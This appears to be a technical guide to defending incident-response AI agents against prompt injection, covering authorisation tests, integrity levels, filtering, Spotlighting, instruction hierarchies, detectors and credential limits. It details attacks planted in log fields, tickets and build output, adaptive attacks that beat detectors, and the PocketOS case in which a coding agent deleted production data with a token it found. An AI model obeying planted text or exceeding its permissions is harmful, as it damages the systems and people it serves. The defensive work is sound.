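| Ruth pastes a command from a web forum and asks whether anyone has tried it. | This is a mention. Ruth didn't write the command or ask the agent to run it. |
| Ruth tells the agent to do what Owen suggested. | This is an order, but it refers to a database that Ruth has no authority over. The agent should ask Owen. |
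| Ruth mentions the agent and orders it to roll checkout back to release 411. | This is an order that passes all five checks. |
| Ruth edits that message to read 401. | The earlier order covered only release 411. The agent should stop if it can, and check the edited message as a new order. |

Ruth's order to follow Owen's suggestion is the easiest to misjudge, because she has the right account, addresses the agent and is talking about the current incident. The agent must work out which action she means before the software can check her authority to order it. If the software checked only that Ruth was on call, she could accidentally authorise any command that a colleague, or an impostor, had posted earlier in the thread.

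## A rule for which text may authorise an action

An incident-response agent should carry out an action only if the action passes two tests:

1. The request test: the request traces to a principal who may order this action on this resource.
2. The argument test: every argument comes from a trusted source, a fixed set of values or an endorsed value.

Arguments are the details the agent fills in when it calls a tool. A rollback has two, the service and the release to return to. If Ruth orders a rollback of checkout but the agent takes the release number from a log line, the action passes the request test and fails the argument test. If a customer's ticket asks for a restart of checkout, the action passes the argument test because checkout is on the company's fixed list of services, but it fails the request test because the customer has no authority to order anything. A system with only one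 of the tests would carry out one of these actions.

Permission to use a tool is too coarse to replace the argument test. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a tool that changes how many copies of a service are running. The tool can add two copies, which is a routine repair, or set the number to zero, which switches the service off.

### Tracing a request to a principal

Software outside the model traces the request. For Ruth's order, it checks her account, the on-call rota and her role. Her authority comes from those records, and the chat message only conveys the order. The rule is therefore compatible with Bilal and colleagues' position that tickets, runbooks and chat transcripts must never directly authorise privileged actions.

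*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a system that also treats the user's request as the only source of authority. If outside content includes an instruction to act, the system reviews later tool calls more closely but never treats the instruction as permission.

Requests often pass through several agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that delegation is meaningful only if every handoff includes an explicit record of where the request came from. Cursor had no such record when Sentry's agent Seer passed it a repair based on a stranger's error report.

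When an alert starts the agent at night, there may be nobody awake to give an order. A service's owners can issue a standing order beforehand for a catalogued action, which is a repair with parameters fixed in advance. For example, the owners of a checkout service might let the agent restart one copy of the service when that copy fails its health check, at most twice an hour. The request then traces back to the owners. The software should read the health check directly and not rely on the agent's account of it.

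### Hardy's confused deputy

The request test names the resource as well as the action because outsiders can otherwise use a program's permissions for their own ends. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered that file, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

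The user was allowed to request debugging output, but not to have it written to that file. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one it was using. An incident-response agent can make the same mistake, because it holds credentials for production and takes server names, release numbers and web addresses from people who have no such credentials.

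Tymshare first let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which identify a file and permit the holder to write to it. Users could then give the compiler capabilities only for files they were already allowed to change. Podala Narasimha proposes a similar rule for agents, under which a tool acts only within the permissions that both the user and the agent have.

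That limit would have saved the billing records, but it would not have stopped the attacks through Jira, Supabase and ServiceNow tickets, because in those the agent used the access of the person running it. The request test therefore depends on who wrote the request, regardless of whose session the agent is running in.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks. They related the definition to integrity, an older idea about how far data may affect more trusted data.

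### Integrity levels and taint

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) sets out the best-known model of integrity, which Kenneth Biba developed for the US Air Force. In the model, every program and piece of data has an integrity level based on how much damage sabotaging it could do. The report's example is a database of transport routes. Many programs need to read it, but very few should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency.

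For an incident-response agent, four levels are enough:

| Level | Who could have chosen the words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3, ordered | A principal, within their authority | Ruth's order to roll back checkout; a runbook that the service's owners approved |
| 2, recorded | Only the company's own systems | A release number in the deployment history; a build's exit code |
| 1, attributed | A known colleague without authority over the action | A comment on an internal ticket |
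| 0, open | Possibly anyone | The requested address in a web log; a message that a package prints |

A request needs level 3, and an argument needs at least level 2. Text at levels 0 and 1 is untrusted. MITRE's levels also had compartments, such as logistics or budget control, so a high level in one area gave no authority in another. Here the compartments can be services, so Ruth's order is at level 3 for checkout but not for the payments database.

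When the agent combines several texts, the result takes the lowest level among them:

`level(result) = min(level(text 1), level(text 2), …)`

Suppose the agent bases a diagnosis on a deployment record at level 2, a colleague's comment at level 1 and an error message at level 0 that quotes a visitor's request. The diagnosis gets the lowest of these levels, min(2, 1, 0) = 0, rather than their average, because an attacker who controls only the error message may still be able to change the diagnosis.

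Taint tracking applies this rule with labels that follow data through a program. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, traces the approach to Denning's 1976 work on how information may flow between security classes. Taint mode in the programming language Perl is a simple version with two levels. It marks data that comes from outside the program, marks values computed from that data, and stops the program before a marked value enters a shell command.

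An agent's labels also have to survive rewording, so *SPA* (2026) gives a summary of a low-integrity email the same low integrity.

One log entry can need several trust labels, because outsiders choose the words in only some of its fields. With a single label for the whole entry, an agent would either ignore good evidence or trust text that an outsider wrote. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) groups log entries by attacker using only the fields that the cloud provider fills in.

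### One log line blocks every repair

MITRE's report proposes three policies for a program that meets data below its own level:

- Under strict integrity, the program may not read the data.
- Under the low-water mark policy, the program may read the data but drops to the data's level. From then on it can change only things at or below that level.
- Under the ring policy, the program may read anything and keeps its own level, but it has to check what it reads.

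An agent under strict integrity could not read the logs, so it would be useless for investigating. The low-water mark policy lets the agent read the logs but then stops it from repairing anything. Each time the agent reads a text with a lower level than its own, it drops to that level. Suppose the agent starts at level 3, and changing a production service requires at least level 2. A single log line at level 0 takes the agent to level 0 and blocks every repair.

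MITRE acknowledged that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and can recover only by restarting. A restarted agent would have to repeat its investigation and would probably read the same log line again.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) proved in *APPA* that no sequence of further reads can clear a block of this kind. Adding a number to a list can't raise its minimum, so the agent would stay at 0 even after reading a hundred reliable records. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the general pattern "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) likewise notes that the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive.

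Some companies may accept this and use an agent that only diagnoses. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system that applies a low-water mark to agents by restricting their tool calls after they read untrusted data.

Taken literally, the policy would block even Ruth's order, because the model reads her message in the same context as the log line, which puts the rollback command it writes at level 0. The software can avoid this by reading Ruth's message directly from the chat platform and checking that the proposed command matches it. This is close to the ring policy. However, MITRE expected the program that reads the data to check it, and engineers to verify that program. Nobody can verify a language model that way, so ordinary software has to do the checking.

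### Endorsement and its limits

An order may leave out an argument that the action needs. If Ruth orders a rollback to "the last good release", the agent has to find the release number. Its answer is at level 0 because the agent has read the log. Endorsement means checking that answer against an independent source, here the deployment history, so that the software can use it in the rollback.

The software first needs to know where each argument in a tool call came from. *ToolFence* (2026) labels every argument as coming from the user, a named tool or the model. If a sensitive argument, such as a recipient, comes from a tool's output, that counts as a reason to refuse the call.

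A source is independent only if neither the agent nor anyone who could have written the value can write to that source. If the agent can edit the deployment history, for example, a planted sentence could lead it to create the record that is later used to confirm its own proposal.

The check also has to test the right property. Perl's taint mode clears the taint mark from text that a program extracts with a pattern, so a program could clear a release number by confirming that it has three digits. That check keeps a hidden command out of the argument, but it accepts both 403 and 430, even if only one is the right release.

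Endorsement should cover one value in one action. Kravchenko and colleagues tie each approval to the exact call and leave the agent's label unchanged. An endorsed rollback therefore doesn't make the agent's next proposal more trustworthy.

Checking a value cannot show that the diagnosis behind it is right. In one example from Pasquini and colleagues, planted text led the agent to blame a compatibility problem and recommend going back to version 5.5 of the MySQL database. A check that this version exists would pass, but the version has a known security hole.

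A fixed set of values has the same weakness, since an attacker who can't add an option may still influence which one the agent picks. Designers should therefore consider what would happen if an outsider chose when to run each catalogued action. Even without an attacker, an agent might keep restarting a service whose real problem is a failing database, as Podala Narasimha describes, and every restart could pass both tests.

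Comparing more sources helps only if they can fail independently. Bilal and colleagues suggest checking whether logs, metrics and traces agree, but warn that related sensors can agree and still be wrong. They would use agreement to decide whether to look further, not as proof.

Both tests also depend on correct labels, so a ticket system that records the wrong author for an emailed ticket would make both unreliable. *Conflux* (2026) proves a related result about keeping agents within their principals' authority, and calls accurate provenance the "most contestable" of its assumptions.

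### The checkout failure at 02:10

Suppose release 431 of checkout goes live at 01:52. At 02:10, more than 5% of purchases are failing. The alerting system, which may order an investigation but not a repair, starts the agent. Over the next ten minutes the agent reads four texts that propose a repair:

- An error entry in the web server's log has a field for the visitor's browser name. The field contains a sentence that blames an outdated web server and recommends upgrading it from a new package source.
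- The build output for release 431 contains a message from one of the installed packages, which suggests installing a missing helper package.
- A colleague in customer support has commented on the ticket that an SRE approved installing the helper.
- Ruth, who is on call for checkout, mentions the agent in the incident channel and orders it to roll checkout back to the last good release.

| Text | Level | Request test | Argument test |
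|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry, browser field | 0 | Fails: a visitor chose the words | Fails: the package source is not on the company's approved list |
| Build output | 0 | Fails: the package's author is not a principal | Passes: the helper is in the company's registry of reviewed packages |
| Ticket comment | 1 | Fails: the colleague can't order an install, and no SRE has ordered one | Passes: it names the same helper |
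| Ruth's order | 3 | Passes: her account, the rota and her role all match | Passes once the software endorses the release number |

The build message and the ticket comment are easy to misjudge because both recommend the helper, a real, reviewed package that might fix the fault. But the colleague may have been repeating the build message, and the two texts together are still at level 0, so the agent should tell Ruth about the suggestion and leave the decision to her and the SRE. It should also report the log entry, because repair advice in a browser field is a sign of an attack.

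For Ruth's order, the software confirms that a rollback is within both her authority and the agent's permissions. The service's name is in her message and on the fixed list. The agent proposes release 430, so the software looks up the deployment history, which only the deployment system can change:

| Release | Live on checkout | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 431 | Since 01:52 today | Current release |
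| 430 | The nine days before that | No incidents |
| 429 | The four days before that | Withdrawn because of a security hole |

The software looks for the most recent earlier release that ran without incident and that nobody has withdrawn. It finds 430, which matches the agent's proposal, so it runs the rollback using the number from the history. If the log entry had led the agent to propose 429, the software would have rejected the proposal, whereas checking only that the release existed would have let it through.

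The rollback could still be the wrong repair. If the cause is an expired certificate at the card payment processor, purchases will keep failing on release 430. The agent should then report that the repair didn't work, and should not try older releases under the same order.

An attacker could also exploit a check that works correctly. Suppose release 431 fixed a security hole that nobody had listed as a problem with 430. Soon after 431 went live, an outsider could send enough faulty requests to trigger the alarm, as Pasquini and colleagues did with their tool. Ruth would see that the errors began just after a release and might give the same order. Her order would be genuine and the release number correct, but the rollback would reopen the hole.

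The company can make this harder by recording which releases contain security fixes and requiring a separate confirmation before anyone rolls one back. It can also run its own test purchases. If those succeed while the error count climbs, the errors may come from someone's faulty requests rather than a fault in checkout.

### What each kind of text may do

The table shows the most an agent may do with each kind of text. "Inform" means the agent may use the text in a diagnosis. "Select" means the agent may use it to help decide which catalogued action to run under a standing order. "Order" means the agent may treat the text as the request for an action.

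| Text | Inform | Select a catalogued action | Order an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log fields and error reports that outsiders can fill | Yes | No, but the agent can look for confirmation in trusted records | No |
| Metrics, exit codes and other values that the company's systems generate | Yes | Yes, if the action is safe even when an outsider causes the reading | No |
| Alerts from the monitoring system | Yes | Yes, for actions that the owners have tied to that alert, but not on the strength of any text it quotes | An investigation only |
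| Build output and messages from packages | Yes | No | No |
| Tickets, chat messages and code-host comments from people without authority over the action | Yes | No | No |
| An authenticated message from a principal, addressed to the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the actions and resources that principal controls |
| A current runbook that the service's owners approved | Yes | Yes, when software confirms that its conditions hold | Only where the owners have made it a standing order |
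| An expired or unreviewed runbook, or an open wiki page | Yes | No | No |
| Deployment history and lists of services | Yes | Yes, and they can supply or endorse arguments | No |
| Another agent's findings, or the agent's own notes from earlier incidents | Yes | Only if everything they draw on could | No, although another agent can pass on a principal's order that the software can verify |

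## Removing or marking untrusted text before the model reads it

A planted sentence can mislead an agent only if the model reads it and gives it weight. A designer can replace the sentence, mark it as outside text, choose a model trained to discount it, or run an attack detector.

| Measure | What happens to the text | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Software swaps each untrusted value for a placeholder | The agent loses the value, which is sometimes the cause of the fault |
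| Marking | The words stay, with symbols or labels that show where they came from | Usually small, though some kinds of marking make text longer or harder to read |
| Training | The text stays as it is, and the model gives instructions in it less weight | Mostly the developer's, with slightly worse answers in one test |
| Detection | A classifier or a second model reads the text first and flags or removes suspected attacks | An extra check on everything the agent reads, and some harmless text lost |

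### Replacing outsiders' words with placeholders

AIOpsShield, the filter that Pasquini and colleagues built against their own attack, relies on outsiders' words appearing in predictable places in telemetry. Engineers run steps 1 to 4 before they deploy the agent, and step 5 runs while it works:

1. **List the entry points.** A crawler explores the application and records the requests a visitor can make. Engineers add any that it missed.
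2. **Plant a marker.** A second program sends faulty requests with a unique string, such as CANARY, in every field it can change.
3. **Find where the marker surfaces.** The software searches all logs, metrics and traces for the string, including copies in a different case or encoding.
4. **Derive templates.** For each kind of log line that contains the marker, a language model writes a pattern that matches the line and picks out its variable parts. Ordinary code does the same for records with a strict structure. The template labels a part as untrusted if the marker appeared there.
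5. **Swap the values.** The filter compares whatever the agent's tools return with the templates and replaces each untrusted value with a placeholder.

If a visitor enters a false diagnosis as a username, the agent sees only a placeholder, as in "`User#12` is not registered". The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that 400 failed logins used the same username. Engineers can read the original text in the log store.

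A pattern that matches the word CANARY might not match a real attack with a lot of punctuation. The set-up therefore substitutes five random strings drawn from all printable characters, and the model must write one pattern that matches all five versions of the line. If the pattern fails, the software returns an error and the model tries again.

The set-up produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel application and 132 for the online shop. When Pasquini and colleagues reran their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. But AIOpsShield finds fields using the same crawler and request generator as the attack, so the attack was unlikely to reach a field that the set-up had missed. The rerun shows that replacement works on known fields, but it is weak evidence that the set-up finds every field an attacker could use.

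Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage here because they can read the application's source code. The argument is good for one version of one application, but a company's telemetry covers more than its website. Manivannan and Alharthi note that the sender of a request to cloud storage chooses the object's name and several search parameters, which the provider logs word for word. A crawler exploring the website might never send such a request. It could also miss an error message that appears only when the database times out, if the database was healthy during set-up.

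Each software release can also add or reword a log line, and AIOpsShield lets through any entry that matches no template. A company can rerun the set-up for every release and withhold free text in unmatched entries until someone has reviewed them. Withholding this text is safer, but it hides new error messages just after a release, when the agent is most likely to need them.

The other premise is that an agent rarely needs what users typed. To test this, Pasquini and colleagues ran an agent on 12 benchmark tasks, three times each, with and without AIOpsShield and with no attack. The agent solved the task in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

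However, all 12 tasks in the test came from only two faults, a missing database user and a wrong port setting, and neither depended on anything a visitor typed. The agent also failed every run of the three tasks that involved analysing the cause, with or without the filter, so the benchmark couldn't show whether replacement makes that analysis harder.

Replacing untrusted values with placeholders could hide the cause of a fault if the input itself triggered it. Suppose an invoice service crashes whenever a customer's surname contains an apostrophe. The agent would see that `Surname#7` and `Surname#31` caused crashes, but not what the two names have in common. Ordinary software could add facts about each value, such as its length and whether it contains punctuation, without showing the agent the value itself. The software could also leave in place any value that appears on a trusted list,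 for example a requested address that matches a real page on the site.

Replacing untrusted text is less suitable for security alerts, because the fields that contain an attacker's message to the model often also contain evidence of the attack. A conventional detection rule can label the type of attack before the filter removes the text, but the agent then can't investigate anything the rule missed.

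Tickets, chat messages and much build output have no fixed template, and agents often read them for their wording. AIOpsShield doesn't protect an agent from text planted in these sources, so a designer needs other measures for them.

### Delimiters, labels and Spotlighting

Marking leaves the words in place and tells the model where they came from. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three ways to do this, which they developed at Microsoft:

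- **Delimiting** puts a symbol before and after the outside text.
- **Datamarking** puts a symbol between all the words, so that an error reads `payment^service^timed^out`.
- **Encoding** converts the text into a code such as base64, which the model decodes as it reads.

With all three methods (delimiters, datamarking and encoding), the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Hines and colleagues tested them on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without marking, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero.

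Datamarking didn't lower the model's scores on four language benchmarks, but it replaces the spaces in a text, so it is poorly suited to configuration files where indentation matters. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much less accurate, although GPT-4 still performed well. Base64 also makes text about a third longer, which adds up when an agent reads thousands of log lines.

Hines and colleagues advise against plain delimiters because an attacker who learns which symbols the prompt uses can include them in their own text. For datamarking, they suggest a reserved character that ordinary text never contains. Software can remove any copies of that character from incoming text before adding its own markers.

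Pandey and Bhujang's tests of defences on security logs show what can happen when an attacker imitates a log's structure. They combined their warning about untrusted data with named tags around each field, then added either the keyword filter or the restricted output.

| Defence | Average attack success | False authority: attack labelled benign | Forged structure: misleading summary |
|---|---|---|---|
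| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% |
| Tags and a warning | 17.3% | 15% | 75% |
| Tags, warning and keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% | 27% |
| Tags, warning and restricted output | 11.8% | 33% | 38% |

Even with tags and a warning, forged structure made 75% of the summaries misleading. A fake closing tag may have made the attacker's verdict look like part of the surrounding report. Software can prevent this by escaping the characters that form a tag. The keyword filter reduced misleading summaries much further, but attackers can choose words it doesn't catch.

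Marking is also weaker when the planted text stays on the agent's task. A false diagnosis, for example, contains no familiar attack phrases, and Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that Spotlighting works mainly by breaking up such phrases so that the model is less likely to react to them.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested this kind of attack in 90 cases at Amazon. In one, a buyer tries to inflate a refund. The user has told the agent to take the amount from the platform's order record, which gives $899.99. In the submitted evidence, the buyer might demand $1,074.99, claim that the displayed figure leaves out a repair allowance, or state that the authorised total is $1,074.99. All three lead to the same wrong payment, but only the first reads like an instruction. Other cases involve an agent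 that maintains an open-source project and reads text from outside contributors.

The table gives average attack success across five models. The Sandwich defence repeats the user's request after every tool result. The last row shows results for a detector that removes suspicious passages.

| Defence | All attacks | Demands an outcome | Misinterprets a value | Misstates the current situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
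| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 15.6% | 12.7% | 11.5% | 18.9% |
| Sandwich | 10.4% | 6.3% | 7.4% | 15.8% |
| Detect and remove | 6.6% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 12.1% |

Spotlighting made almost no difference overall, and none of the measures did well against false statements about the situation. This makes sense, because spotlighting marks a log line as data, and the agent's job is to draw conclusions from data. Zhang and colleagues tested only the delimiter version, so their result doesn't rule out a larger benefit from datamarking or encoding.

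In their cases, the user's request also always named the record or procedure that settled the question, an advantage the agent may lack during an outage. A designer can copy this by telling the agent, for instance, to take release numbers only from the deployment history, but enforcing that rule requires software outside the model.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user's message and the user's message above tool results. OpenAI later added a rank for the application's developer, just below the system prompt. Model developers train their models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict.

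Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, wrote this ranking as a procedure. The model starts with every possible response and takes the messages in order of rank. Each message narrows the set to the responses that satisfy it:

`allowed after = allowed before ∩ responses that satisfy the message`

If a message would leave no acceptable responses, the model ignores it and keeps the previous set of responses. For example, if the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN and a tool result contains a request for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the tool result.

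The procedure only resolves conflicts between instructions, and a planted repair instruction may not conflict with any others. Suppose the system prompt allows repairs, Ruth asks the agent to fix checkout, and a log line recommends upgrading the web server from a new package source. An upgrade is consistent with all three messages, so the ranking alone gives the model no reason to reject it. If the system prompt forbids new package sources, the log line conflicts with it and the system prompt takes precedence. A designer should therefore state the agent's limits in the system prompt, even though software must also enforce them. False statements about the system are even harder to handle, because the procedure ranks only instructions.

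Training data may also undermine the ranking. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that models learn to trust system and user messages partly because ordinary conversation data contains so many examples of a model obeying instructions. But *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reports that models sometimes give tool results too much weight. It speculates that this happens because tool results in training are usually correct, since a script's output is often a better guide to the facts than the user's belief. Telemetry is usually correct too, so models may give it too much weight for the same reason.

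Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini against a second model that kept rewriting its attacks in response to GPT-5 Mini's answers. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the share of attacks the model resisted in OpenAI's fixed prompt injection test rose from 44% to 100%. Its science and mathematics scores stayed about the same, but the share of comparisons in which its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

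Then 127 paid participants attacked the models and could revise their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. A second check on the model's answers lowered the figure to 7.1%.

Newer models do better on developers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives corresponding failure rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores. According to figures cited by Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8.

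A small failure rate can still matter when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 330 attempts. AIOpsDoom sent 120 requests in a single run. This estimate is rough because real attempts aren't independent. Some set-ups may resist every version of an attack, and others may fail repeatedly.

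OpenAI's test also uses GPT-Red, the automated attacker OpenAI used in training, and counts instructions that redirect an agent beyond the user's request. A false diagnosis that keeps the agent on its task is a different problem, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claims of authority may also remain a problem, since *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, lists accepting authorisation it can't verify as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. A designer can reasonably choose a model for its injection results, but shouldn't widen the agent's permissions because of them.

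### Why detectors miss text planted in logs

Before the agent reads a piece of text, a detector estimates whether it contains an attack. Shah ran several detectors on the 32 attacks in LogJack, and Pasquini and colleagues ran three on the telemetry from AIOpsDoom.

| Detector | Attacks | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield, from Microsoft | LogJack | 1 of 32 |
| Model Armor, from Google | LogJack | 0 of 32 |
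| Protect AI's open-source classifier | LogJack | 1 of 32 |
| Prompt Shields, from Microsoft | AIOpsDoom | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, from Meta | AIOpsDoom | 0% |
| DataSentinel, from academic researchers | AIOpsDoom | 15% |

Azure Prompt Shield caught only the LogJack payload marked "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Protect AI's classifier also flagged one of the ten harmless controls. Shah tested AWS's Bedrock guardrail too, but it doesn't inspect tool results, so it never examined the planted text. A company that switches on a guardrail should check that it covers tool results as well as user messages.

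The detectors in LogJack flagged the same payloads when Shah submitted them without log formatting. Developers train these detectors mainly on ordinary prose and known attack phrases, so the log formatting that makes a planted command look routine to an agent also hides it from the detectors.

A company could therefore extract each untrusted field, as AIOpsShield does, and give the detector only its value. Neither study tested this. It might help against LogJack's commands, but it would help less against AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses, because they contain no instruction for the model to change its task.

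DataSentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it, and DataSentinel flags the text. A false explanation of a 404 error usually passes because it is unlikely to stop the model from repeating the word.

A detector that knows the agent's task can do better. Zhang and colleagues tested one, from a defence called DRIFT, that uses a language model to find and remove text that conflicts with the user's request. It reduced average attack success from 17.0% to 6.6%, and the agents still completed 98.0% of their tasks when there was no attack. For two models examined more closely, it fully removed 78% to 85% of the attacks that demanded an outcome, but only 26% to 34% of those that misinterpreted a value or misstated the situation. Rewording the attacks left a similar gap, so the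 original phrasing isn't the only cause.

A filter that deletes whole log entries can hide evidence from the agent, because an attacker could add a well-known injection phrase to a request that also carries a real attack. It is safer to replace the suspicious value, keep the rest of the entry and alert a person. The absence of an alert is very weak evidence that an entry is safe, given how much these detectors missed.

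### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from attacks that were written before the test and not revised when they failed. A real attacker can study a defence and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way, using automated search, a model trained to write attacks, and a competition with more than 500 participants. In the original evaluations, attacks had success rates near zero against most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

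Attacks from a standard fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and the Sandwich defence. Automated search raised the success rate to more than 95% against both, and from 2% to 96% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. The search also got past the detectors from Protect AI, Meta and Google more than 90% of the time, and a fourth detector, PIGuard, 71% of the time. DataSentinel failed too. Many of the successful attacks presented the harmful step as company policy or as something the agent had to do before it could finish its task, much like the invented procedures in LogJack.

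These attackers had more help than an outsider writing into a company's logs usually would. The search program received a confidence score after each attempt on a detector, and Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power. An outsider may never learn whether the agent even read the text, but can practise elsewhere, because anyone can download the open-source detectors and many companies use the same commercial models. The 90% figures therefore don't predict how often an attack on a particular agent will succeed, but they show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence of safety.

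Nasr and colleagues also conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks isn't enough, and that developers need to generate new attacks during training. Guo and colleagues did this, and so did OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra, which may partly explain why their results are better than Meta SecAlign's. Detectors can still stop careless attackers with little overhead, but Nasr and colleagues found that combining several didn't solve the problem.

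None of the 12 defences replaces untrusted values before the model reads them. When those values are replaced, an attacker gains nothing from better wording, because the model never sees it. The attacker has to find a field that no template covers, or a value that evades the pattern meant to catch it. Pasquini and colleagues tested AIOpsShield only with their original attacks, so it still needs a test by someone looking for these gaps. Engineers can run one by planting new markers through routes the crawler didn't use and checking whether any reach the agent.

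## Limiting what the agent can do after it has read untrusted text

Filters, markers and training make a model less likely to obey planted text, but a designer should still assume that it sometimes will, and limit what it can do when it does. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger any action with harmful side effects once an agent has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this goal with current kinds of language model, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

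### Read-only credentials and separate identities

An agent whose credentials can't change anything can't carry out a planted repair, even if an attacker controls it completely. Kubernetes grants permissions as verbs, such as "get" or "delete", on types of resource. By default, Podala Narasimha gives agents only read verbs, and only in the namespaces (sections of a cluster) where they work.

Some permissions that look harmless can lead to much wider access. For example, an agent that can read stored secrets may find a password that lets it make changes. Podala Narasimha therefore excludes permission to read secrets, issue access tokens, edit the permission rules or run commands inside a container. The programs behind the agent's tools hold the credentials and never include them in their output. Log tools also need to remove any keys that an application has logged by mistake.

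A read-only agent can still mislead an engineer or leak what it reads, as the agent in GitLost did. If the company wants automatic repairs, a separate identity should hold the permission to make them. In Podala Narasimha's design, a "reader" agent queries the logs and has no outside network access, while a "planner" agent proposes changes and never receives raw log text. An attacker who takes over the reader gains only its read access. This protection is much weaker, though, if the planner accepts whatever the reader reports without checking it, as Cursor did with Sentry's agent Seer.

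### PocketOS: a deletion with no attacker

An agent can use any credential it finds, whether or not anyone meant it to. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database this way in 2026. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is separate from the live system. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

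Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* describes an agent that deleted PocketOS' production data in nine seconds, although nobody had planted any text for it to read. The agent needed a token for the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and its founder, Jer Crane, said he had no idea that it could also delete volumes.

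PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, but no software enforced them. This is common. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that agents load, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model.

Railway offers tokens that cover a single project or environment, but this token covered the whole account. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab admits that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and added the same delay to the API.

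A token that covered only staging would have protected the production database. A read-only identity would not have been enough, because the agent could still have picked up the stronger token. The agent therefore also needs a workspace that contains no credentials for other jobs. When a credential failed, this agent looked for another one instead of stopping to ask, so a limit is reliable only if the agent can't remove it or get around it.

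### Catalogued actions instead of a shell

An agent with a command shell can do anything its account permits, and any file it reads may contain text that leads it to run a harmful command. Restricting the shell to a few familiar commands offers less protection than it seems to. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant may only find and move files, but planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The standard `find` command can also run other programs on the files it matches.

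One option is the action-selector pattern, in which developers write a fixed set of actions and the model only chooses among them. In the strict form, the model turns a user's request into an action and never sees the results, so text in the data can't influence it. An incident-response agent has to read the evidence before choosing, so planted text can still influence which action it chooses.

Suppose a company has 12 services and lists four actions the agent may propose for each: restart one copy, add two copies, pause background jobs, and return to the previous recorded release. An attacker with full control of the model could then propose only 48 actions. Engineers can review all 48 in advance and remove any that would be dangerous at the wrong time.

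If a tool lets the agent choose arguments freely, software has to check those as well. Podala Narasimha puts a gateway between the agent and its tools to check each call's arguments against written rules. One rule forbids reducing a service to zero copies. The cluster's API also enforces this rule, so it still applies if the agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen token.

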